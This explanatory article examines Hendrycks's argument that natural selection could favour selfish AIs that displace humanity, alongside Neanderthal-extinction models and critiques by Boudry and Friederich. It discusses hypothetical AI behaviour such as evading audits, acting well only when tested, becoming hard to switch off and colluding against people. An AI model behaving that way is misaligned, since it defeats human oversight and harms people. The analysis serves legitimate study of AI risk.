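# Could AI displace humanity as other species were displaced? The evolutionary argument and its critics

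## How one species displaces another, and what happened to the Neanderthals

The evolutionary argument about artificial intelligence (AI) holds that AI systems could displace humanity the way one species displaces another. The fullest statement of the argument is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Displacement here means that a population loses resources, numbers or control to a competitor, with extinction as the extreme case. When two populations live on the same resources and one uses them better, that one tends to grow and the other to shrink, sometimes until it dies out. Neither has to attack the other, or even notice it.

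### Selection and competition

In natural selection, variants that leave more copies become more common in a population. A variant's fitness is how widely it spreads. An AI system has no offspring, so its fitness is how much people or other machines copy it, imitate it or keep it in use. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that together suffice for natural selection: individuals vary, they pass their traits on, and the variants spread at different rates. These conditions do not require genes or living things, which is why people thought to apply them to software. Hendrycks uses the same conditions, calling them variation, retention and differential fitness.

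The argument combines two processes that biologists distinguish. Selection changes the traits within a population. If hares with thicker coats survive more winters, later generations will have thicker coats, but the species remains. Competition between populations can eliminate one of them, even before either has evolved, as when a plant from overseas crowds out a native one within a few seasons. For AI to displace people by this route, selection among AI systems would have to favour traits that spread AIs at human expense, and AIs as a population would then have to outcompete humans, though either could happen without the other.

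In ecology, the principle of competitive exclusion states that two species living on the same limiting resource in the same way cannot coexist indefinitely. The Soviet biologist Georgy Gause gave the classic demonstration in the 1930s with two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism. Each species flourished alone in a tube of food, but when the two shared a tube, one eliminated the other.

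The usual mathematical form is a pair of equations named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. Write N₁ for the number of residents and N₂ for the number of newcomers:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − (N₁ + bN₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − (N₂ + bN₁)/K₂)

The left side is each population's growth rate. K is its carrying capacity, the number the land can support when the other species is absent, and r is its growth rate when it is rare. The competition coefficient b measures overlap. At b = 0 the two populations have no effect on each other, and at b = 1 a newcomer takes as much from a resident as another resident would.

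Suppose the land can support 100 residents or 200 newcomers, perhaps because the newcomers have better tools, and suppose b is 0.9. When a few newcomers arrive, the 100 residents take up only 90 of the newcomers' 200 places, so the newcomers multiply. As the newcomers approach 200, they take up about 180 places on land that has only 100 for residents. Resident deaths now exceed births however few residents remain, and their population falls to zero. The decline can be slow. If a small resident population would grow by 2% a year with the land to itself, it now shrinks by about 1.6% a year, halving about every 43 years.

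Now lower b to 0.3 and leave everything else alone. Two hundred newcomers would fill only 60 of the residents' 100 places, so the residents can hold on. Setting both growth rates to zero gives the resting point:

N₁ = (100 − 0.3 × 200)/(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 44

N₂ = (200 − 0.3 × 100)/(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 187

Both populations persist, although the residents lose more than half their number. The dividing line in this example is b = 0.5, the ratio of the two carrying capacities. The growth rates r affect how long the process takes but not who survives, and the model has no term for hostility.

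Real coefficients are hard to obtain, but geneticists have estimated one for a human case. The 2025 paper *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers* used ancient DNA to study the arrival of farmers among the hunter-gatherers of central Europe. It puts b at about 0.2, as if the two groups shared a fifth of their resources, with three to seven times as many farmers as hunter-gatherers. This low figure fits the long period in which the two groups lived in the same region. Competitors often coexist, as *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* (2023) points out, but coexistence requires a particular balance of food supply and ways of living.

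### The disappearance of the Neanderthals

The Neanderthals are the obvious test case because, of all the species humans may have displaced, they were the most like us. They lived in Europe and western Asia from about 400,000 years ago and vanished around 40,000 years ago, within some thousands of years of modern humans spreading across Europe. The two groups interbred, and *Neandertal Demise* (Villa and Roebroeks, 2014) cites an estimate that 1.5 to 2.1% of the DNA of people outside Africa comes from Neanderthals. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (2025) reports that nobody has substantiated proposals of direct confrontation between them.

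Researchers still disagree about why the Neanderthals disappeared. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, sort the explanations into four groups: small and fragile populations, a changing environment (including new diseases), competition with modern humans, and absorption through interbreeding. These can all be partly true at once.

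Climate alone seems a weak explanation for the Neanderthals' disappearance. They had survived earlier cold phases, and Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018), in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*, note that their numbers, at least in Germany, may have peaked just before modern humans arrived. Anthropology.net (2026), in *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction*, describes a computer model of Europe between 55,000 and 27,000 years ago in which climate rarely drove the Neanderthals to extinction unless the incoming modern human population grew large. A University of Cantabria study, reported in ABC Color's *Un estudio vincula la expansión del Homo sapiens con la desaparición neandertal* (2026), also concludes that the expansion of modern humans contributed to the disappearance, and that contact between Neanderthal groups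 had helped them survive environmental change.

The case for fragility is that there were never many Neanderthals. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) modelled how a small population is affected by inbreeding, chance, and Allee effects, which are difficulties (such as finding a mate) that grow as a population thins out. Their results suggest that small numbers alone might have been enough to cause the extinction, even if Neanderthals had matched modern humans in every ability and never competed with them.

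New DNA evidence makes it harder to believe that inbreeding helped cause the Neanderthals' extinction, at least in one region. *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026) reports on DNA from 27 individuals who lived in what is now Belgium and France between 49,000 and 40,000 years ago. Almost none had closely related parents. The underlying study, *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, also looked for a build-up of harmful mutations, which geneticists have seen in other species nearing extinction, and found no significant difference between early and late Neanderthals. Two of its three comparisons came fairly close to the usual significance threshold (P values of 0.096 and 0.08), so this is only weak evidence against a build-up. Late Neanderthals were also not genetically healthy everywhere. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic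 history of Late Neanderthals* (2026) traces most of them across Europe to a single expansion from southwestern France about 65,000 years ago, which left them genetically very uniform.

Competition is the longest-standing explanation for the Neanderthals' extinction. *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) combined data from archaeological sites with reconstructions of past climate and found that the two species occupied similar niches, which means a high b in the equations above. Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction* reports that in simulations by climate scientists at the Institute for Basic Science in South Korea, only competition could explain such a rapid extinction.

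Villa and Roebroeks reviewed the archaeology and did not find Neanderthals inferior in any respect that would explain their extinction, contrary to the traditional view that modern humans prevailed because they were more intelligent. A competition model is therefore more plausible if it does not rely on a difference in intelligence. *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) presents such a model. It starts from the Lotka-Volterra equations and gives each population a "culture level", which roughly represents the size or sophistication of its toolkit. Larger populations are more likely to produce innovations, and a higher culture level raises the carrying capacity, so population size and culture reinforce each other. A population on its own can settle in either of two stable states: small with little culture,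 or large with a lot.

In this model, a small group of modern humans with a higher culture level can drive out a larger local population of Neanderthals, even when the two species have the same mental abilities. This is more likely when populations grow faster than culture changes, or when a cultural gap also makes the competition more lopsided. The model shows that a cultural difference could have been enough, but doesn't show that this was the cause. A follow-up model by Wakano and colleagues, which added geography, produces long periods of coexistence except where the niches overlap almost completely. It leaves out interbreeding and any copying of skills between the species, and copying is the obvious way for a population with poorer tools to catch up.

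In the worked example, the residents, with a carrying capacity of 100, and the newcomers, with 200, could be biologically identical and differ only in which of the two stable states they had reached through their history.

Some researchers doubt that modern humans needed any advantage. In the Lotka-Volterra equations, if b is 1 and the carrying capacities are equal, neither species has an edge and chance decides which survives. Kolodny and Feldman (2017) explored roughly that situation in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*. In their model, bands of hunter-gatherers die out at random, and a copy of another band, of either species, takes over the territory. Occasionally a band of modern humans also arrives from Africa. If modern humans die out in Europe, later migrants can re-establish them, but no migrants replenish the Neanderthals,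 so the Neanderthals eventually disappear.

Researchers disagree about how long chance alone would have taken to replace the Neanderthals. For a Europe of 5,000 people in bands of 50, and an overlap of 12,000 years, Kolodny and Feldman calculate that the record would contradict pure chance only if territories changed hands less than about once in 500 years. Shultz, Montrey and Shultz (2018), in *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement*, find that chance would have been much slower. They simulated a line of 50 Neanderthal and 50 modern human bands, with the two species competing for each vacancy at the border. At even odds, each species won about half the runs, while at odds of 52 to 48 the fitter species was virtually certain to win. For chance to complete the replacement within 10,000 years, bands would have had to last about four years each, too short to raise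 a child to maturity. If bands lasted 20 years, the two species would have had to be in contact for at least 50,000 years.

Part of the gap between these results probably comes from geography. In Kolodny and Feldman's main model, any band in Europe can replace any other, while in the Shultz model only two neighbours at a single border compete, which makes replacement by chance much slower. Europe was presumably somewhere in between. Shultz and colleagues' objection to the inputs of Kolodny and Feldman's model seems harder to answer. If modern humans could keep moving into Neanderthal territory but Neanderthals could not move into theirs, something must explain the difference, and it may well be fitness.

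The 2025 model by Amadei and colleagues also includes no selective advantage, but in it modern humans absorb the Neanderthals by interbreeding. In each round of immigration, modern humans replace a small fraction of a tribe's breeding adults, and everyone then mates at random. If they replace 2 of every 30 adults, the Neanderthal share of the variants of any given gene after j rounds is (1 − 2/30)ʲ. After about 77 rounds, 99% of the tribe carry only the modern human variant of that gene. At one round every 150 years, this takes some 11,500 years. Across the range of plausible settings, the model gives 10,000 to 30,000 years.

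Absorption on this scale should have left late Neanderthals with a lot of modern human ancestry, but the one from Vindija in Croatia, who lived about 40,000 years ago, had only around 2%. Amadei and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that gene flow was uneven, so that the last people recognisable as Neanderthals came from isolated groups. They do not present absorption as the only cause. Their model also assumes that the modern human population supplying the immigrants was so large that migration never depleted it. By most estimates modern humans were far more numerous than Neanderthals, but nobody has a compelling explanation for this, and a lasting difference in numbers is close to being a difference in fitness.

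The Neanderthals are therefore a weaker precedent for AI than they first appear. If competition with a cultural advantage removed them, the precedent is fairly close, because a population with better tools and growing numbers displaced one that was no less intelligent, without anyone having to intend it. If interbreeding absorbed them, they are partly ancestors of the people who replaced them, and software has no obvious equivalent. If chance and steady migration replaced them, superior ability played no part. Climate and inbreeding look like weaker explanations than they once did, and pure chance requires generous assumptions about time. The evidence therefore leans towards competition having played some part, though it does not show that the more intelligent species won.

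Sahlins and Osborne argue that theories of the Neanderthals' extinction tend to reflect the fears of the societies that produce them (*News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties*, 2026, an excerpt from Peter Sahlins's book *Neanderthals Among Us*). A story about a clever newcomer that makes the old inhabitants redundant is easy to believe in the 2020s, which is another reason to be cautious about it. But if the Neanderthals turned out to have died of something else, the argument about AI would lose only an example, because competitive exclusion does not depend on how they died.

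### From Butler's machines to the gorilla problem

The comparison between machines and a rival species is nearly as old as the theory of evolution. On 13 June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, then a young sheep farmer and later a novelist. Butler (1863) treats machines as a new kingdom of life, beside plants and animals, that improves far faster than either. He writes that watches may one day drive clocks extinct, and that people are building their own successors as the dominant creatures on earth.

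The letter is satirical in places, but Butler recognizes that machines evolve according to their usefulness to people, as plants and animals evolve by natural selection. He also sees that machines will depend on people until they can reproduce unaided, and he expects people to want to remove that limit. In the letter, machines end up keeping humans as humans keep horses and dogs, well fed and probably happier than before. Butler still calls for the immediate destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun.

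Butler reworked these ideas in the novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose inhabitants have banned advanced machinery. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, mentioned the novel in a 1951 talk and suggested that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. The version now in common use comes from *Human Compatible* (2019) by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who called it the gorilla problem. The ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now survive only as far as humans allow. Russell asks whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than they are.

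Gorillas are a different case from Neanderthals because they hardly compete with people for food. Human farming, logging and hunting have a very large effect on gorilla numbers, while gorillas have no noticeable effect on human numbers. The Lotka-Volterra equations can represent this with a high value of b for the effect of humans on gorillas and a value close to zero for the reverse. The gorilla comparison therefore requires a large difference in power, but not that the two species share a way of life. Its typical result is a population that survives in reduced numbers and no longer decides its own future. Despite its Darwinian framing, Hendrycks's paper never mentions Neanderthals. It refers to gorillas, an invasive species, and humanity as a "second-class species".

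## Hendrycks's case that selection will favour selfish AIs

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may come to dominate AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He infers that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish and spread in ways that harm people. He grants that altruistic AIs might be the fittest, or that people might always control which AIs spread, but he thinks neither will happen by default.

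In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, a version of his case written for TIME, Hendrycks (2023) illustrates the process with a chief executive who takes on an AI assistant. At first it drafts emails and suggests purchases. It does this well, so the executive lets it run the inbox, then gives it access to bank accounts, then sets it open-ended goals such as planning a marketing campaign, and checks its work less and less. Companies that delegate less to AI fall behind. Nobody decides to give up control, but the executive's role becomes largely nominal. Hendrycks expects the same pressure to act on nations.

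### How AIs meet Lewontin's conditions

Hendrycks expects many different AIs, not a single dominant one. Companies, armies and private users want different things and will adapt general models to suit themselves. Varied groups of models also tend to make better predictions than any one model, and a single fault is less likely to bring all of them down. The AIs will also differ in how strictly they follow rules. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while another might tell its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options, so it does better whenever breaking the law undetected would give it an advantage.

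Inheritance is the easiest condition to meet, because selection requires only some resemblance between one version and the next, not literal reproduction. Developers copy and adjust existing models, and AIs can imitate one another. Even a team that trains a model from scratch usually reuses earlier designs and data.

AIs also spread at different rates, because people keep and copy the ones that work. Merely seeming useful also helps an AI spread, as does being hard to switch off. A company is more likely to drop a system it can easily do without than one it depends on for its daily operations.

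Hendrycks thinks competition has already made AI less safe. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. The systems that replaced such programs learn for themselves, and even their makers struggle to explain what they do. This is reasonable evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence that they will end up with selfish AIs.

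### Selfishness without intent

Hendrycks defines selfishness by what an agent does, whatever it intends. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. This behaviour can spread without the lions knowing anything about genes. Likewise, an AI that automates a job comes into wider use while a person loses work. Hendrycks counts this as selfish even if the AI has no concept of humans. He also counts as selfish an AI so charming that people refuse to part with it, and one that helps developers build more capable systems that humans find harder to understand.

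This broad definition of selfishness makes the second premise easier to satisfy but less alarming. Power looms spread at the expense of weavers, but they did not displace humanity. Hendrycks replies that many things that evolve are not agents, and many cannot exist without people, whereas AIs can act and might eventually manage without us. On this view, the danger comes from selfishness combined with agency and independence, and the loss of a job to AI is an example of selfishness only.

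The word "selfish" also changes meaning between levels of selection. AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures*, a summary of a chapter section in Hendrycks's 2024 textbook, places selection among AIs at the level of information. It says that individual animals can gain by helping their relatives, but that information has no similar reason to be altruistic. In that sense, almost any design that spreads is selfish, including one that people copy because it serves them well. The conclusion about displacement needs the narrower sense, in which a design spreads at people's expense, and Lewontin's conditions do not guarantee that designs will spread this way.

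### The Price equation

For a formal justification of Lewontin's conditions, Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. He does not write it out, but a common form is:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is the trait of interest, w is the number of copies an individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. The left side is the change in the average trait, multiplied by the average number of copies. The covariance on the right is the effect of selection, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The last term covers changes that happen in copying.

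Suppose half of all deployed agents follow their rules strictly (z = 0) and half laxly (z = 1). People copy each strict agent once and each lax agent 1.1 times on average, perhaps because lax agents finish more tasks. The average number of copies is then 1.05, and the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025. If every copy is exact, the last term of the Price equation is zero, and the lax share rises by 0.025/1.05, or about 2.4 percentage points. It reaches 52% after one round, 72% after ten and 99% after fifty, even if nobody wants lax agents.

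The last term can change the outcome, though. If developers inspect the new copies and make 5% of the lax ones strict, the lax share settles at 45%. If they correct at least one lax copy in eleven, lax agents gradually die out. The result depends on whether developers can recognise lax agents and correct them faster than selection spreads them.

### How strong would selection be?

Hendrycks argues that the conditions for natural selection are bound to hold among AIs, so the only open question is how intense it will be. But most of the argument that AIs are a threat still has to be made, because his own examples of things that evolve include languages, musical genres and car designs, which meet the same conditions and are mostly harmless.

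Hendrycks concludes that the intensity of selection depends on how fast AIs adapt, how varied they are and how hard their makers compete, and he expects all three to be high. In the worked example, competition sets the size of the lax agents' advantage. With a 10% advantage, they reach 99% of the population in about 48 rounds, or eleven months if a round takes a week. With a 1% advantage, they need about 460 rounds, or almost nine years. Faster adaptation shortens the rounds but doesn't determine which agents win. If customers preferred strict agents, faster adaptation would make the population safer sooner.

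*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) shows how quickly selection among AIs can work. The experiment used populations of twenty agents that ran the same language model and differed only in their standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, the agents solved an arithmetic problem and earned money for any answer. One market fined them for mistakes, while another charged them for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. New agents with reworded copies of successful agents' instructions replaced those that went bankrupt. The agents did not know the payment rules and received no feedback, so they could not have been scheming.

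Over ten runs, average accuracy in the market with fines rose from 37% to 94%. In the market that charged for text, it fell from 37% to 10%, although nobody rewarded wrong answers. Agents that wrote less were cheaper to run, but they also worked out less of the problem. In a control condition without selection, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, which was not a statistically significant change. Since accuracy did not fall there, rewording alone does not explain the fall in the market that charged for text.

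The experiment supports Hendrycks by showing that selection can ruin a trait that people care about but nobody pays for, even when the agents differ very little. But Pilgrim and colleagues chose a harsh market. An agent with average starting costs would have gone bankrupt in its fifth round, and real customers would presumably notice that nine answers in ten were wrong. Neither of the traits studied was selfishness, and accuracy rose under a different payment rule.

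### Why cooperation might not protect people

Hendrycks accepts that natural selection often produces cooperation. Vampire bats, for instance, feed hungry members of their group. But he argues that the mechanisms behind such cooperation would mostly fail between AIs and people.

Direct reciprocity requires two parties to meet repeatedly, and each must expect to gain more in return than it loses by helping. Indirect reciprocity works through reputation, so others must be able to learn who has been helpful and have something to give in return. Hendrycks thinks both could work while AIs are about as capable as people, but that once AIs are far more capable, people would have little to offer and AIs would do better to exchange favours among themselves. He makes the same point about trade in his lecture slides on the argument.

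Kin selection favours helping a relative when rB > C, where B is the benefit to the relative, C is the cost to the helper and r is how closely they are related. (The 2023 paper has the inequality the wrong way round.) Hendrycks argues that people are more closely related to cows than to AIs, so kin selection would make AIs favour one another. The information that language models share with us from learning on human writing would not be enough to make kin selection favour helping people. This is because r concerns the trait that causes the helping, relative to the rest of the population, so helping people would have to spread the AI's own tendency to help.

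Group selection can favour individuals that help others when groups containing many of them outcompete other groups. It would protect people only if mixed groups of humans and AIs did better than groups of AIs alone, and Hendrycks expects the AI-only groups to do better. Group selection can also make group members hostile to outsiders, as chimpanzees are to neighbouring troops.

Another hope is that more intelligent AIs will be more moral because they reason better about morality. For this to keep people safe, reason must be able to discover moral truths, those truths must be good for humans, and AIs must act on them. Hendrycks argues that it would be reckless to rely on all three assumptions, though he does not claim that any of them is false. For example, an AI that concluded it should maximise total pleasure might replace people with digital minds that produce pleasure more efficiently.

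These arguments are verbal. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen soon objected, asking why Hendrycks had drawn such extreme conclusions without a formal model when biology and economics have many such models.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, have since built a formal model of when reciprocity would protect people. In it, an AI lineage can spend resources on helping people or on copying itself. Helping humanity as a whole gives a lineage no advantage over its rivals, because they benefit too. However, AIs of one lineage share software and infrastructure, so they can all fail together. If people are then more likely to restore the AIs that helped them, selection can favour helpfulness even though it slows copying in normal times.

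This protection works only if people can tell which AIs have helped them and AIs still need people in order to recover. Selection favours no helpfulness at all if people's accuracy in choosing which AIs to restore falls below a certain level, or if AIs become good enough at restoring themselves. Checking AIs also takes effort, while everyone shares the benefits, so people may leave it to others. Lo and Zhao find that even if some helpfulness survives, it may be too little to prevent human decline. But if AIs cannot restore themselves at all, the human population in their model never falls to zero.

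The model therefore partly supports Hendrycks. His pessimism about reciprocity is justified if AIs become independent of people, but much less so before then.

*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) simulated agents built on language models and reports that selfish agents did badly in all of its short games, occasionally killing one another pre-emptively. This result counts against a general claim that selection favours selfishness. It is weaker evidence about relations between people and AIs, because the simulated agents benefited from one another's help, and Hendrycks himself expects AIs to cooperate with other AIs.

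### Fitness convergence

In many earlier accounts of AI risk, the training of one very powerful system goes wrong, and it seizes power to pursue a goal its makers did not intend, such as making paperclips. Hendrycks thinks this is unrealistic in a world with many AIs, because one obsessed with paperclips would lose ground to those that were not. He also distinguishes selfishness from seeking power, since an agent may spread better by giving some of its resources to new agents similar to itself, or even by sacrificing itself for them. He thinks some misalignment is inevitable, but that a small amount need not be fatal, and that people are more likely to lose their position gradually than in a sudden coup.

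The earlier accounts often rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as power and survival. Hendrycks instead proposes "fitness convergence". If some AIs can edit their own values, those that care only about spreading would gain ground on those that spend resources on beauty or friendship. Eventually, the successful AIs would all value fitness above everything else. These AIs would spread deliberately, whereas elsewhere in the argument AIs need not intend to spread.

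Menezes (2016) had similarly argued, in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, that the goals of any intelligence within an evolutionary process reduce to persistence. Menezes argues that without evolutionary pressure, a sufficiently advanced AI would simplify its own goals until it did nothing.

Fitness convergence seems to require competition so fierce that no AI could survive if it valued anything besides spreading. An AI with secure resources could use some of them for things that do not help it spread, as wealthy people do. Small disadvantages also take a long time to matter. In the worked example, a variant with a 1% advantage takes hundreds of rounds to become dominant, and correcting about 1% of the copies each round would cancel that advantage.

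*Utility Engineering* (2025), which Hendrycks co-wrote, tested whether existing language models preferred outcomes in which AIs like themselves multiplied. The researchers scored each outcome by how similar the new AIs were to the model and how much they reproduced, then compared the scores with the model's preferences. They found a moderate correlation, above 50% for some models. They also found that larger models were strongly averse to gaining power by force. The researchers describe the correlation as preliminary, and it does not show that selection caused the preference, which models could have absorbed from human writing.

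Some people would welcome AI successors. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes a definition of successionists as people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand over the world to it, even if humans died out. Torres distinguishes them from people who want humans to become digital beings. Hendrycks replies that successionists confuse evolution with progress, and that unchecked selection could leave the AIs in permanent conflict, which would be bad for them too. He adds that even for someone who wants to settle the universe with digital life, delay would mean losing at most a few galaxies a year, which is negligible beside the risk of ruining the whole future.

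### The remedies and their limits

Hendrycks does not think displacement is inevitable. He recommends combining several imperfect safeguards, hoping that each will catch some of what the others miss.

The first is to train AIs on better objectives. These might represent several moral views at once through a simulated parliament whose members bargain and vote. But training rewards what people can observe, so an AI might behave well only when it detects a test. Volkswagen, for example, fitted cars with software that reduced emissions only during official tests.

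An artificial conscience would be a separate module inside the AI that checks possible actions and blocks immoral ones. Researchers could also inspect a model's internal workings for signs of deception. Hendrycks admits that these workings may be too complicated to understand. He also admits that selection could favour AIs that sincerely but wrongly believe their plans are harmless, and checking their honesty would not reveal the mistake.

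He also proposes a coalition of AIs that would restrain any member trying to dominate, much as groups of humans have banded together against tyrants. He calls it an AI Leviathan, after the sovereign power in Thomas Hobbes's political philosophy. The coalition would fail if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, and it would be disastrous if the AIs colluded against people. To prevent collusion, he suggests making AIs depend on human wellbeing in order to spread. Lo and Zhao's model suggests that such dependence could protect people, but Hendrycks expects selection to favour AIs that can do without people, because they would be more efficient.

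Hendrycks takes aviation as a model for regulating AI, but he wants governments to act before a disaster. He also wants companies and countries to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to reduce the pressure to compete. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he co-wrote, is more specific about control. It recommends keeping AI systems under direct human authority and giving them duties of loyalty and openness like those of a professional adviser. They would also need people's informed consent for important decisions.

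His most contentious proposal is to give AIs no rights for the next several decades, and to avoid building any that can suffer or would otherwise deserve rights. He accepts that people and AIs might one day share a society fairly. Until then, a right not to be switched off would remove one of the main ways people can influence which AIs spread.

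## The objection that AIs are bred by people, not selected in the wild

A common reassurance about powerful AI is that it has no evolutionary past. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that AIs will not crave dominance as people do, because natural selection did not produce them. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), an essay for general readers, the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes LeCun's view that AI systems "did not pass through the crucible of natural selection" and so never needed a survival instinct.

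Hendrycks challenges this by arguing that AIs are evolving now. If today's models already vary, inherit traits and spread at different rates, their lack of evolved ancestors is not very reassuring. Boudry had shared LeCun's assumption and found Hendrycks's paper alarming, so he set out to refute it with Simon Friederich, a philosopher who worries about AI more than he does.

### Darwinian spaces

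In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they argue that little follows from this, because the conditions are only a minimum and dog breeding meets them too. Hendrycks's examples of selfishness come from lions, cuckoos and parasites, which evolved without a breeder. According to Boudry and Friederich, he shows that AIs undergo natural selection in a broad sense, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses which variants reproduce.

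To measure the difference, they borrow "Darwinian spaces" from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith. These are graphs in which each axis is a feature of an evolving population, such as how accurately its members reproduce or how much their success depends on their own traits rather than luck. Textbook cases of natural selection cluster in one corner. Empires are a marginal case because they grow and conquer but have no distinct offspring. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they spread at different rates but never mutate.

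AIs differ from wild populations in where their variation comes from. Organisms vary partly because of errors in copying DNA, which in complex cells generally occur no more than once per ten billion letters per generation. Computers can copy a file exactly, and a population of exact copies has no differences for selection to act on. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a study of whether language models can reproduce with heritable variation, reports that a lineage that copies itself perfectly stops evolving. Variation among AIs may therefore come mainly from deliberate changes. But Lewontin's conditions do not require variation to be accidental, and in the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, rewording the agents' instructions produced enough variation for selection to work quickly.

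AI developers also copy features from rivals and from openly published models. Animals inherit mostly from their parents, so their lineages branch and stay separate. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection weakens as lineages mix in this way. That is not obvious, because bacteria also swap genes across lineages, which is one way antibiotic resistance spreads. If a trick for passing safety tests were profitable, it could spread through the industry faster by copying than by inheritance.

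AI designs can also change in large leaps, while wild populations mostly change in small genetic steps. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AIs that design successors that may have little in common with them, while people decide how much computing power each design receives. Average fitness can fall in this model, even towards zero, because a good design may not have good successors. But Harris proves that if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of founding a line of copies of itself, the population concentrates at the highest fitness it can reach. Large leaps therefore make evolution less predictable without necessarily making selection weak.

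The objection therefore rests mostly on the last difference, foresight. People choose which changes to try and which results to keep, and Boudry and Friederich think choosing what to keep matters more. Even if every change were random, breeders who kept only docile animals would end up with a docile breed.

### Domestication and market competition

Biologists usually count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. Dogs mostly qualify, but house cats do only in part, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich regard current AIs as thoroughly domesticated by this standard. OpenAI decided what to build and release, so GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild.

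Dogs show that harsh selection need not produce selfishness. For generations, people killed dogs that attacked humans, or refused to breed from them, and most breeds are now friendly. Fighting dogs are aggressive because their breeders wanted them to be. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated does not mean safe. An army could breed AIs to kill, and they would still be domesticated as long as the army controlled which ones it copied.

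The comparison also casts doubt on Hendrycks's broad use of the word "selfish". The breeder's taste is enough to explain a spaniel's floppy ears, without saying that the dog's genes manipulate people into copying them by making it cute. Hendrycks's example of an AI too charming to give up looks much like the spaniel. Boudry compares such products to cigarettes, whose makers designed them to be addictive. A government can regulate a company that causes this kind of harm, even though the user may suffer just as much when blind selection is the cause.

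AIs might be easier to tame than animals in one respect, because they inherited no instincts from wild ancestors. Boudry points out that cattle still struggle at slaughter after thousands of years of breeding, because breeders never fully removed the animals' wild instincts. But language models learned from the writing of humans, who have plenty of evolved instincts, and Boudry himself attributes much of the models' apparent scheming to imitation of human text.

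A harder problem for the domestication argument is that competing breeders might produce something none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich point in reply to aviation and nuclear energy. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. Legal settlements over security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt Pan Am. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, although critics had expected competing operators to cut corners. Competition causes some products to fail, but customers, courts and regulators largely determine which ones.

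These examples show that competition does not always erode safety, and Hendrycks accepts this. But they are a weaker guide to AI, because a plane crash is public and kills the airline's own customers, whereas harm from AI may be hidden or fall on people who are not customers. Boudry and Friederich also concede that AI has too many uses for regulators to list its likely failures in advance, as they can list loss of coolant for a nuclear reactor. They further concede that engineers understand the workings of deep learning systems much less well than those of aircraft.

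They answer the first difference by arguing that varied uses bring varied tests and rules, none of which seems likely to favour selfishness. On the second, they point out that breeders succeeded for millennia without knowing any genetics, but admit that this sometimes went badly, as when potato breeders produced poisonous varieties.

Hendrycks anticipated much of this objection in an appendix to his 2023 paper, arguing that breeders' choices are mostly "a function of competition". A company might prefer the safest agent, but it will tend to choose the one that keeps it in business. If it breeds out selfish traits and loses some performance as a result, a rival can sell the fitter version. Breeders can also lose the power to choose. Once people depend on certain AIs, replacing them could be as impractical as shutting down the internet to build a more secure one.

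This reply shows that competition limits what breeders can do, but not that it pushes them towards selfish AIs. Boudry points out that companies, customers and regulators mostly want AIs that obey and help. Even a hostile government has no use for a weapon that might turn on its owner. Whether people select AIs deliberately therefore seems to matter less than either side suggests. It matters more whether they can detect a harmful trait and whether they lose anything by tolerating it.

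### What breeders can see

In the earlier example of strict and lax agents, whether the lax ones spread depends on how many of them auditors catch. People make 1.1 copies of lax agents for every copy of a strict one. If auditors remove 10% of the lax copies, the relative copying rate falls to 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and lax agents decline. If lax agents learn to avoid detection and auditors catch only 5%, the rate is 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045, and lax agents spread.

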